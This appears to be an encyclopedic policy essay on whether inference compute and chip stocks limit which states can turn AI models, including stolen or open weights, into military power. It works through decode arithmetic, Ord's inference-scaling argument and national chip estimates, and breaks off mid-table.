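# Inference compute and deployment scale as limits on AI military power

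## Model weights, inference and the claim about military power

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained AI model, rather than to train it. Several writers on AI and security argue that inference compute will decide which states gain power from AI, and that having the best model will matter less. They reason that anyone who gains access to a model's file can copy it, whereas the chips needed to run it are expensive and come from a handful of companies, and a government can block their sale. A state that steals a rival's best model may therefore lack the chips to run it often enough to matter in a war. How far this is true matters for two policies that governments already dispute, restricting chip exports and openly releasing strong models.

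### How a model produces a token

A large language model has an architecture, which is the fixed plan of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers that fill in the plan. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips, but in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND describes the result as "just a file, a few gigabytes or terabytes in size". Running the trained model is called inference.

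Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND (2024), in a report on protecting weights from theft, estimates about four tokens for every three words. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results in a working memory called the key-value cache. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so for every new token the chips must again fetch weights from memory and combine them with the cache to calculate which token should come next.

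Memory makes decode slow. The chips perform only about two arithmetic operations for each byte of weights they fetch, by the count of Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. A simple division gives the ceiling for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth (bytes per second) ÷ bytes of weights read per token

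DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. At half a byte per weight, the machine running it must read 18.5 gigabytes from memory for each token. If its memory delivers 819 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most about 44 tokens a second for one user, however fast its processors are. This is why AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory placed beside the processor. In Ma and Patterson's tables, one HBM stack of the 2023 generation delivers about 1,250 gigabytes a second, compared with 51 for an ordinary memory module.

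R1 can leave most of its weights idle because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its designers divided much of the network into sub-networks, called "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The machine must still hold every expert in memory, since the next token may use different ones. The largest models are too big for any single chip, so several chips must split the weights and exchange results as they work.

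In discussions of deployment, a copy means one stream of work, not a second set of weights. Many streams can share one loaded model because the chips can fetch a weight once and apply it to every stream that needs it. But each stream adds arithmetic and keeps its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. Yuan and Long estimate that a machine with eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that dominated AI data centers in 2023 and 2024, has enough memory for about 2,200 R1 streams of 32,000 tokens each. The same machine serves about sixteen users if each is to get a comfortable 17 tokens a second.

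An operator with little traffic also pays far more per token than one with a great deal, because simultaneous users share the same weights. Yuan and Long put the cost of a million output tokens at about $21 on that single machine and at $0.26 on a cluster of 96 chips, where thousands of simultaneous users keep all the experts busy. Their paper argues for a rival chip, which gives them a reason to emphasize the gap, but the direction of the effect follows from the sharing of weights.

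Newer models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. Developers have found that using more computing power on each task, a practice known as inference scaling, often improves results. This occupies chips for longer, so the same hardware can handle fewer tasks. A data center draws roughly twice as much electricity as the rated power of the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments. By that rule, 100,000 H100s, at 700 watts each, need about 140 megawatts.

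### Three levels of possession

"Having" a model can mean having its weights file, running one copy, or running very many copies. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much these differ.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines. One such model is Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to Moonshot AI's release page, *Kimi K3*. A user post on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, gives the download size as about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on one consumer hard drive. The trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 is also open-weight. Stanciuc (2026) reported its release in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one. Mozilla's *The State of Open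 Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the full recipe for the training data. It puts open models about four months behind closed ones.

A state can also steal a model's weights, or approximate the model by distillation, which means training another model on the stronger one's outputs. War on the Rocks, a military affairs outlet, describes distillation as replacing the costly phase of building a model with cheaper imitation. Anthropic, an American developer with a commercial interest in the matter, lists distillation as one reason Chinese laboratories have stayed close to American ones. A state that obtains a model by either method still needs chips to run it.

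Running one copy of a model this size takes a large machine. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips or eight comparable AMD chips. Eight GB300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the weights with room for caches. Older chips have less memory, so an operator needs more of them. The post *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* reports a working installation on 16 H200s, and the cloud company Hyperstack used 32 H100s.

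Hyperstack offered its chips for rent through cloud computing, in which a customer uses chips in someone else's data center over a network and pays by the hour. All 32 chips cost $64 an hour at the rate for spare capacity, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. Any state and many armed groups could afford that, provided someone would rent to them. The same installation can also serve more than one stream. vLLM publishes settings for up to 56 simultaneous requests on sixteen of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so the boundary between running one copy and running many is gradual.

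An intelligence service that wanted a model to monitor thousands of sensor feeds around the clock would need entire data centers and the power to run them. How much it could monitor would depend on the country's stock of chips. To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

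The H100e is a convenient unit, but it leaves out memory, which is a problem when memory limits decode. According to IFP, an American think tank, the H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more, and more advanced, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The two chips count as nearly equal in H100e, even though the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI itself calls the measure an imperfect proxy for real performance.

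Export controls, which forbid companies to ship listed goods to certain destinations or require them to get a government license first, target this stock. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and has since added HBM. Heim told ChinaTalk that the HBM restriction probably affects running models more than training them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a comparison with a factory, in which a country with few production lines can still build a flagship product but cannot build many. Chip controls also face a difficulty that missile controls do not, because a buyer who cannot import a chip may be able to rent time on the same chip abroad.

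### The argument in four premises

American policy writing often claims that a country's computing power limits how much AI it can deploy. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the nation with the strongest computing base to remain able to deploy AI systems at scale, even as models become more efficient. The RAND commentary describes AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on a country's computing power. Both are mainly about economies and technological leadership. Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, applies the argument to armed forces, which need continuous inference at scale: "The recipe may be free, but every organization still needs its own kitchen." Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives a theoretical reason why stolen weights might lose value as inference grows more expensive.

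1. The military effect of AI depends on how much AI work an actor does.
2. Chips limit how much AI work an actor can do.
3. A few states hold most of the chips and can withhold them from others.
4. Therefore leaked, stolen or openly released weights add few militarily capable actors.

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights seems to contradict the claim that inference compute limits military power. It treats the computing power for inference as a small hurdle, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and calls abuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible". Much of the conflict disappears when the levels of possession are distinguished. Designing a weapon is a one-off task that needs only one good result, and an actor who spends ten million tokens on it pays $50 at half a cent per thousand. Surveillance is a volume task, whose value grows with the amount of work done. A program that consumes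 100 billion tokens a day costs $500,000 a day at the same price, and it can run only if enough chips are available. The claim about military power concerns volume tasks, so how widely it applies depends on how much of war consists of them.

That makes premise 1 the most open to challenge. It would be false if the AI uses that mattered most in war were one-off tasks, such as finding one flaw in an enemy's air-defense software. It would also fail if the main effect came from small models that run on chips inside drones or missiles, because their number depends on the supply of cheap electronics and airframes. Dotterrer stresses that a model that performs brilliantly in a Virginia data center is no use at the front if the hardware there cannot run it. The premise could also fail if extra AI work stopped helping. For example, an air force that already has ten times more targets than munitions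 gains little from a longer target list.

Premise 2 might also be wrong because electricity, trained staff or usable data could limit the work before chips do. Small models could also become good enough. *Small models, big threats (2026)* treats models below 30 billion parameters as increasingly practical on low-cost hardware, partly because engineers can store each weight with fewer bits. Falling costs alone would not refute the premise, because cheaper inference lets every state run more copies, whether it has few chips or many. They would refute it only if, beyond some amount of AI work, the side with more chips gained no military advantage from its surplus.

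Concentration, the first half of premise 3, can be checked by counting clusters. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. The power to withhold is harder to establish. Large-scale smuggling, unmonitored cloud rental, a successful Chinese chip industry or a good chip built from parts that nobody can ration would each undermine it. Yuan and Long describe such a chip, the Skymizer HTX-301, which uses older manufacturing technology and ordinary memory in place of HBM. They calculate that a $19,000 card could hold all of R1, but at a cost of about $12 per million tokens, some 46 times the figure for their 96-chip cluster. On those numbers, almost anyone could afford to run a few copies, but running very large numbers of them would still be expensive.

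Premise 4 is the conclusion, and a counterexample would be a state or armed group with little computing power that became markedly more dangerous after it obtained a model's weights. Even if the other premises hold, the conclusion has two difficulties. First, "militarily capable" has no fixed threshold. A middling power needs to outmatch its neighbor, not the United States, and a few thousand chips might be enough. Second, the conclusion could be true for reasons other than a lack of computing power. Dotterrer puts heavy weight on engineers who can adapt a model to a military problem and on how quickly an organization adopts it. If a leak strengthened nobody, a shortage of such engineers would explain it as well as a shortage of chips, so the outcome alone would not show that the argument about computing power is correct.

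Seven kinds of evidence bear on the argument, and no single kind tests every premise.

| Evidence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments about weights and computing power | Whether premise 4 follows from the others, and for which tasks |
| Calculations of how many copies a country's chips could run | Premises 2 and 3: the size of the limit and how unequally it falls |
| Experiments on how results change with computing power | Premise 2: whether more computing power keeps improving results, and whether small models catch up |
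| The record of export controls on China | Premise 3: whether a state can withhold chips in practice |
| Chinese military procurement records | Premises 1 and 2: which AI work the PLA, China's armed forces, pays for and what hardware it needs |
| AI use in the wars in Iran and Ukraine | Premise 1: whether military effect has come from volume, from one-off tasks or from on-board models |
| Forecasts of how many states could run frontier AI at scale | Premises 3 and 4: whether the group stays small |

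## Theoretical arguments about weights and computing power

### Why inference scaling could make stolen weights less valuable

For several years developers improved language models mainly by scaling up pre-training, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Anyone who copies the weights of such a model gets the full benefit of its developer's spending without paying for it. Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, considered how the value of the weights would change if further gains came from inference scaling instead.

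In an October 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ord supposes that training levels off at about the standard of OpenAI's GPT-5 while the computing power spent on each task rises a hundredfold. A given stock of chips could then run only 1% as many copies, and take on 1% as many tasks, as it could with an equally capable model that owed its ability to pre-training. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still pays to run the model, which is most of the total cost for a heavy user. The theft therefore brings "relatively little economic benefit". Open-weight releases lose value for the same reason. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord summed up the new terms for users of open weights as "bring your own compute", and thought they would apply to spies as well.

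The argument rests on a division:

W = C ÷ c

W is the number of tasks an actor completes in some period, C is the computing power it has for inference in that period, and c is the computing power each task takes. Ord's appendix puts c at roughly the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in an answer, so c rises with a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning. (In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count.)

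Suppose two states run the same model. The larger state's chips can generate 10 billion tokens a day and the smaller state's 100 million.

| Tokens per task | Larger state, tasks per day | Smaller state, tasks per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

If each state uses the model to check each sensor feed once an hour, at 10,000 tokens a check, the larger state can monitor about 42,000 feeds and the smaller about 420. If c rises a hundredfold, those numbers fall to about 420 and 4.

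The larger state has a hundredfold advantage in both cases, because c cancels out of the comparison. But a smaller state with only 400 feeds worth watching could cover all of them at the lower value of c, and its rival's extra chips would bring no benefit on that task. At the higher value, it could cover only 1% of them. Inference scaling therefore matters to the military argument mainly because it increases the number of tasks that require more than a modest stock of chips.

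Researchers disagree about whether c is rising. In *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, Ord attributes 82% of one model's gain on a set of hard math problems to longer reasoning, which made each use up to 30 times as expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast, so the burden may not last. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research objects that larger tasks take more computing power, just as they take a person more hours. It counts a gain as inference scaling only if the cost rises relative to what a human would charge, and it suspects that most of the progress in 2025 came from other sources. If so, a stock of chips completes fewer but larger tasks and does as much labor as before, and stolen weights would keep more of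 their value than Ord's scenario implies.

The scenario also requires pre-training to stall. If larger training runs still produce better models, the weights keep gaining value. Developers are still building bigger models. Kimi K3, for example, has nearly three times as many weights as Ord considers typical of GPT-4's generation.

### How much a thief saves

Ord's rough figures for a GPT-4-level model are a trillion weights, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer. On those figures, pre-training uses as much computing power as generating 10 billion answers. A thief who wants 10 billion answers therefore avoids half the total computing power needed by stealing the model. If answers become a hundred times longer, the same theft avoids only about 1%. A thief who wants just a thousand answers avoids more than 99.99% at either answer length.

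The February version of Ord's essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), did not make this exception. It said that inference scaling would reduce the value of securing weights, because a thief would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year. The October version changes this to "somewhat reducing" and adds that inference scaling could increase the danger from an actor who wants very good results on a few tasks, such as acquiring information about chemical or biological weapons.

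Cost also doesn't fully measure what a state gains from stolen weights. A government might own plenty of chips but lack the researchers or data to train a strong model at any price. For that government, the stolen 1% is the part it could not have bought. 80,000 Hours recorded Ord's view that an actor rich in computing power might turn modest weights into "something amazing", though he added that such an actor could have trained its own model anyway. This case only slightly weakens the claim that leaks create few new military powers, because a state with that many chips is already a strong power. But a leak could matter a good deal between two large powers.

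### One-off and volume tasks

The formula counts all tasks alike, but their military value accumulates in different ways. An actor needs W to reach one for a one-off task, such as designing a warhead, finding a way to break an enemy's cipher or finding a single flaw in the software of an air-defense network. Once engineers have a working design, running the model again adds little, and the outcome then depends on factories and soldiers.

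The value of a volume task grows with W. Military examples include translating intercepted calls, comparing today's satellite images with yesterday's, planning repairs for a fleet of aircraft and watching thousands of the military's own networks for intruders. An army that can translate only a tenth of the calls it intercepts will miss most of what the enemy says, however good the translations are.

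The last row of the table shows why a shortage of chips does little to prevent one-off work. At a billion tokens per task, 100,000 times the amount in the first row, the larger state finishes in under two and a half hours and the smaller state in ten days. Both states end up with the design, and the delay matters only if the outcome of the war depends on those ten days. Ord mentions a scale-up of the same size and says an actor who applied it to a few important tasks could "operate at the level of a new tier of model".

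*Scaling inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more reassuring. It argues that terrorist groups would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen model and that, between states, the one with more chips and power could outcompete the other. It gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on a reasoning test. At that price, a hundred tasks would cost $300,000, which many armed groups could afford, while a hundred thousand tasks a day would cost $300 million a day. The argument about terrorist groups therefore holds for work that requires a large number of tasks, but not for a group that wants to build one particular thing.

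Some one-off tasks need many chips. Finding a single software flaw may take millions of attempts, and a plan to stop an invasion must be finished before the landing. A software flaw also loses its value once the enemy fixes it, so an attacker who needs a new one every week must keep repeating the search, and the task is no longer one-off. The defender has a larger task from the start because it must look for every flaw, while an attacker can succeed with one.

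### Weaker models, plateaus and special assets

An actor with only a few tasks may not need to steal model weights. Forethought's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves performance about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training (0.7 orders of magnitude). By that rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times more inference performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, conclude that inference scaling can narrow the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. They note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An actor who wants one good answer can use far larger multiples. With fixed computing power, an actor with many tasks would complete only a ten-thousandth as many if each used 10,000 times more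 inference.

Ord notes that results often stop improving after a few tenfold increases in inference compute, and that getting past such a plateau takes substantial research. The gains are largest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming, so extra inference helps some military work more than others. An attacker can try a suspected software flaw on a copy of the program and learn quickly whether it works. But a new explosive has to be tested on a range, and more suggestions from the model are of little use until someone has tested the earlier ones.

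Access to a test range or secret test results may matter more than chips. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for improvements that come from combining a model with something its developer does not have. Their examples include undisclosed software vulnerabilities, expertise in stealth technology, and specialized hardware such as sensors. A state with good secret data and a few copies of a model could do better at a particular task than a state with many copies and no such data. Goemans and colleagues say the size of these gains is very hard to estimate because outsiders cannot test them.

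### Distillation and unreleased models

Developers can use extra computing power to train models as well as to answer users' requests. A developer lets a model reason at length, selects the good answers, trains a new model to produce them without the long reasoning, and repeats the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself with the help of a search through possible moves. Each round of training taught the program to predict what the search would find. By the end it played at a professional level even with the search turned off.

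Ord thinks it is unclear whether the method would work as well for language models, because each round might take too long or the gains might soon run out. If it does work, the expensive reasoning ends up in the weights, so c falls again and a thief who takes the weights gets that reasoning without paying for it. In a comment on *Scaling inference*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that developers have good reason to work this way. Instead of serving customers with a model that costs a thousand times the usual amount to run, a company can use the same chips to train a successor that costs a hundred times the usual amount, then one that costs ten times, then one that costs no more than usual. It might not release the intermediate models.

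The weights most worth stealing would then be those of models that no customer had used. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion by asking how a thief could profit. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were better than anything on sale, the developer could release its own best model and undercut the thief. Banerjee thinks a thief might sell the weights to another government for $100 million or more, but doubts that they would be worth much while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

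He sees more value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made research at OpenAI five times as fast, a rival that stole it could hope for a similar speed-up. The rival should expect somewhat less, because AI research is partly a volume task. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on the same scarce chips, and five times as many ideas help less when there are chips to test only a few of them. But a discovery that halves c has to be made only once, and it doubles the work that every chip in the country can do. Research could therefore loosen the limit on volume tasks, though a laboratory with few chips may make fewer such discoveries.

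Banerjee also lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development as misuses of a stolen model, although mass surveillance requires running the model many times and the other two may need only a few good answers.

### Whether a government can withhold inference

Developers prefer to train a large model on chips in one place. Inference spreads more easily across many sites, so Ord expects chip export controls, data center monitoring and identity checks on cloud customers to be less effective against it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that inspectors would have to monitor every instance of inference, which would be difficult. One remedy it proposes is to keep a model's weights in a few highly secure locations, but this would not help once the weights have leaked.

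A state under export controls could therefore assemble its C from smuggled machines, small cloud contracts and older chips in universities. Each site would still need a machine large enough to hold the model, and spreading the machines across sites would not increase the total inference they could run. Dispersal therefore weakens the power to withhold chips (the second half of premise 3) but does not affect premise 2.

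Lennart Heim expects the controls to affect deployment more than the training of any single model. In the ChinaTalk interview, recorded in late 2024, he said that a Chinese company could still find the roughly 20,000 chips then needed for a competitive model, but that a country short of chips might be able to serve only one million users instead of ten million. He presented this effect on deployment as a possibility and said that China's ability to deploy at scale "remains to be seen."

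Heim was describing a whole economy, but an army does not have to share chips equally with civilian users. RAND's factory comparison suggests that a country short of chips can still supply a few priority projects. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise argues that the decisive factor is whether China can concentrate enough computing power on its priorities, not its national total. In wartime, a government could give its armed forces first claim on the chips.

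Training also takes computing power away from inference. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of how AI contributes to national power, counts only the computing power left over from training as available for inference, and reports that training recently took nearly 70% of AI data center capacity. A state that runs stolen or open weights can skip most of this training. Suppose one country has ten times as many chips as another, but uses 70% of its computing power for training and gives 2% of the rest to its armed forces. If the smaller country's total computing power is one unit, the larger country's armed forces get 0.06 units for inference. The smaller country trains nothing and gives its armed forces 20%, or 0.2 units, more than three times as much.

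The larger country could respond by moving chips out of training and civilian use, and it has far more to move. This reserve matters more in a long war than in a short one that begins by surprise. In the formula, C must therefore mean the chips a military can use when it needs them, for which the national inventory is only an upper limit.

### Efficiency gains help both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, studied the cost of training before inference scaling became prominent. In their model, better chips and algorithms increase the performance that a given investment can buy, which has two effects. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by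 2021. The performance effect is that a fixed investment buys better performance over time, so the largest investors move ahead as others reach their earlier level.

The same reasoning applies to running a model. As c falls, some small states will have enough chips for tasks they could not run before, while the ratio between large and small states stays the same. Whether that ratio still gives large states a military advantage depends on the task.

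Pilz and colleagues contrast applications that have a performance ceiling with zero-sum contests. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain and others catch up. An air force that already finds nearly every vehicle in its satellite images is in a similar position. In a zero-sum contest, value comes only from doing better than the opponent, and a small lead can bring a large reward. The paper's examples include financial trading and courtroom argument. Attack and defense on computer networks are much the same, since each side's improvement reduces what the other can achieve.

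The paper also anticipated the argument about deployment scale. It suggests that even near a performance ceiling, large investors might defend against misuse by using their "superior quantity of inference compute" to run more copies of a model, or faster ones. That could work for a defender who uses the extra copies to find and repair software flaws before an attacker finds them. But the authors warn that some technologies favor the attacker whatever the scale of deployment. In their example, even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

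## Calculations of how many copies a country's chips could run

To turn a count of chips into an amount of AI work, an analyst must estimate how many tokens the chips can generate and how many tokens it takes to do a person's work. In October 2025 Epoch AI made both estimates for OpenAI and concluded that the company had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers". The same arithmetic applies to a country or an army.

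### From chips to digital workers

Epoch AI inferred from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed, 480,000 chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that chips in service achieve 5% to 30% of their rated speed, and so estimated about 10²⁵ operations a day.

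A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, had between 50 and 300 billion active weights, which means 100 to 600 billion operations per token. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

An estimate based on usage figures was similar. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for software that calls the model directly, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of about 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day in July 2025, so Epoch's estimate is at least the right order of magnitude.

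The conversion from tokens to people is much less certain. Epoch AI did it in two ways. One assumes people think at about 380 words a minute and counts the tokens in an eight-hour day of thought. The other uses tests by METR, a research group that gives AI models software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour.

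| Basis of the conversion | Tokens per human working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |

Together they gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Other forecasters have divided the available computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain. By that method, OpenAI's chips amount to only about 100,000 workers. The choice of method therefore changes the answer far more than any likely error in the chip count, which Epoch AI thinks is accurate to within about 30%.

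Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with these AI workers, because people do many things that the models of 2025 could not do with any amount of computing power. The number also applies to only one model at one moment. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100e, which would support about 11 million workers at the same share and rate.

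At the central values, each H100e supports about 15 digital workers, and each worker accounts for about 2.7 million tokens a day. One stream running continuously at 31 tokens a second would generate that many, so a digital worker is roughly one copy in continuous use.

### The smallest machine that can run a copy

The rate of 15 workers per chip is an average for a large fleet. It does not apply to a single chip, because a machine that cannot hold a model's weights in memory cannot run even one copy at a useful speed. The floor is:

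memory of all the chips ≥ number of weights × bytes per weight + memory for the caches

Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model to date when Moonshot AI released its weights in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot AI stores most of K3's weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each, which keeps the file to 1.56 terabytes. Sixteen H100s have only 1.28 terabytes of memory, so an operator would need at least twenty to hold the weights alone. Sixteen H200s have about 2.26 terabytes, which is enough to hold them. Mistral Large 4 is smaller, and at half a byte per weight, its trillion weights would fit on seven H100s with a little memory left for caches.

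A machine close to the minimum size needed to run Kimi-K3 runs it slowly. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* measured 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, or less than three for each request. The cache shared by all users had space for about 309,000 tokens, less than a third of the longest text K3 can handle in one request.

The user attributes the low speed mainly to the H200's lack of hardware for K3's 4-bit format, which forces the chip to convert the weights as it works. Memory bandwidth does not explain it. K3 must read about 58 gigabytes of weights for each token, and sixteen H200s can read about 77,000 gigabytes a second, so the theoretical ceiling for one user is around 1,300 tokens a second, and the installation reached little more than 1% of that. Total output was still rising at 54 requests, and better settings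 or newer chips would improve it. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor of AI infrastructure, notes that Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more chips. A small state could buy or rent that many, but an operator who buys only the minimum gets much less work out of each chip than OpenAI does.

### Trading copies for speed

An operator can use the same chips to run many slow copies of a model or a few fast ones. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) works through an example of this tradeoff for AI 2027, a scenario of extremely rapid AI progress, using 1,000 units of a projected inference chip. Each chip has 17.8 terabytes of memory, which it can read at 720 terabytes a second, and the model's weights occupy 5 terabytes.

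To run as many copies as possible, the operator loads the full weights onto every chip. This leaves about 11 terabytes per chip for caches. A stream with 20,000 tokens of text needs about 25 gigabytes of cache, so each chip has room for 440 streams and the 1,000 chips can run 440,000. Each time the streams advance by one token, the chip must read the weights and every cache once, a total of 16 terabytes. At 720 terabytes a second, each stream can advance 45 tokens a second.

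To make the copies fast, the operator spreads one set of weights over ten chips and runs only ten streams on it. The ten chips have a combined bandwidth of 7,200 terabytes a second and read 5.3 terabytes per token, so each stream advances by about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips form 100 groups and run 1,000 copies.

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
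| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second in total | about 20 million | 1.35 million |
| Time for one copy to write 100,000 tokens | 37 minutes | 74 seconds |

The fast copies work 30 times as quickly, but total output falls by 93%. In the fast arrangement, the chips spend nearly all their bandwidth reading the weights, and each reading serves only ten streams instead of 440. The calculation uses a projected chip, and Dean assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay, which makes the fast arrangement look better than it would be.

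An army's choice depends on how soon it needs the answer. Slow copies are good enough to translate last night's intercepted calls, but a staff with two minutes to decide whether an incoming track is an airliner or a missile could not wait 37 minutes for a long chain of reasoning. A state with plenty of chips can reserve some for fast copies and leave the rest on volume tasks, while a state with few must give up most of its volume to run fast copies. The number of chips can therefore matter even for a task that needs a single answer, if the answer is urgent.

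### How many chips each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips it makes itself), and the remaining 18% in the rest of the world. By this measure, the United States has about seven times as much as China.

Estimates for China are the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* aims to cover every chip that Chinese users could reach, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Domestic chips account for about 900,000 of this, legal imports for 460,000, and smuggled chips for a similar amount. The largest part, about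 1 million, is chips in other countries that Chinese customers use remotely. The chips inside China therefore come to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate of China's share.

Single sites differ even more than national totals. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that had about 81,000 H100e of computing power in August 2026, all from Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. The Horinger estimate is based on satellite images and company disclosures. Analysts estimate a building's electrical power from its cooling equipment and take moving fans on the cooling towers as a sign that it is operating.

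Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for its rated speed. Its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity for its 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. A country that relies on Ascends therefore needs about twice as much power for the same rated speed. The extra power is expensive, but a state with abundant electricity could accept that more easily than a shortage of chips.

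### Why counting chips gives a different ratio

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected a much smaller American lead, with 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI) in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China, a ratio of about three to one. This count gives slow and fast chips the same weight. CSIS acknowledges that the American chips are faster and that the real gap is therefore larger.

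China's total included 1.9 million H20s and B20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, 1.9 million Ascends, and 790,000 older Nvidia chips. In ChinaTalk's figures, about 1.5 million H20s are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, because each H20 performs about 15% as many operations a second. An Ascend 910B counts as about a third of an H100 and a 910C as about three-quarters.

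At ChinaTalk's conversion rates and mix of models, CSIS's 4.6 million Chinese accelerators equal about 1.9 million H100e. The American share, 72% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide, is about 14 million, or roughly one H100e per accelerator. Counting in H100e instead of accelerators therefore raises the American lead to between seven and eight to one, in line with Epoch AI's shares. The choice of unit explains most of the difference between the ratios, although CSIS also projected more chips for China, especially older Nvidia models, than ChinaTalk later found in sales data.

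### From sixteen chips to a national fleet

The table below applies Epoch AI's rate to three chip stockpiles of very different sizes. The last column shows the results if each task takes 100 times as much computing power, as in Ord's scenario for inference scaling.

| Stock | H100e | Digital workers, central rate | Digital workers, 90% interval | Central rate, hundredfold cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
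| Sixteen H100s | 16 | 230 | 13 to 10,000 | 2 |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 1.2 million | 68,000 to 51 million | 12,000 |
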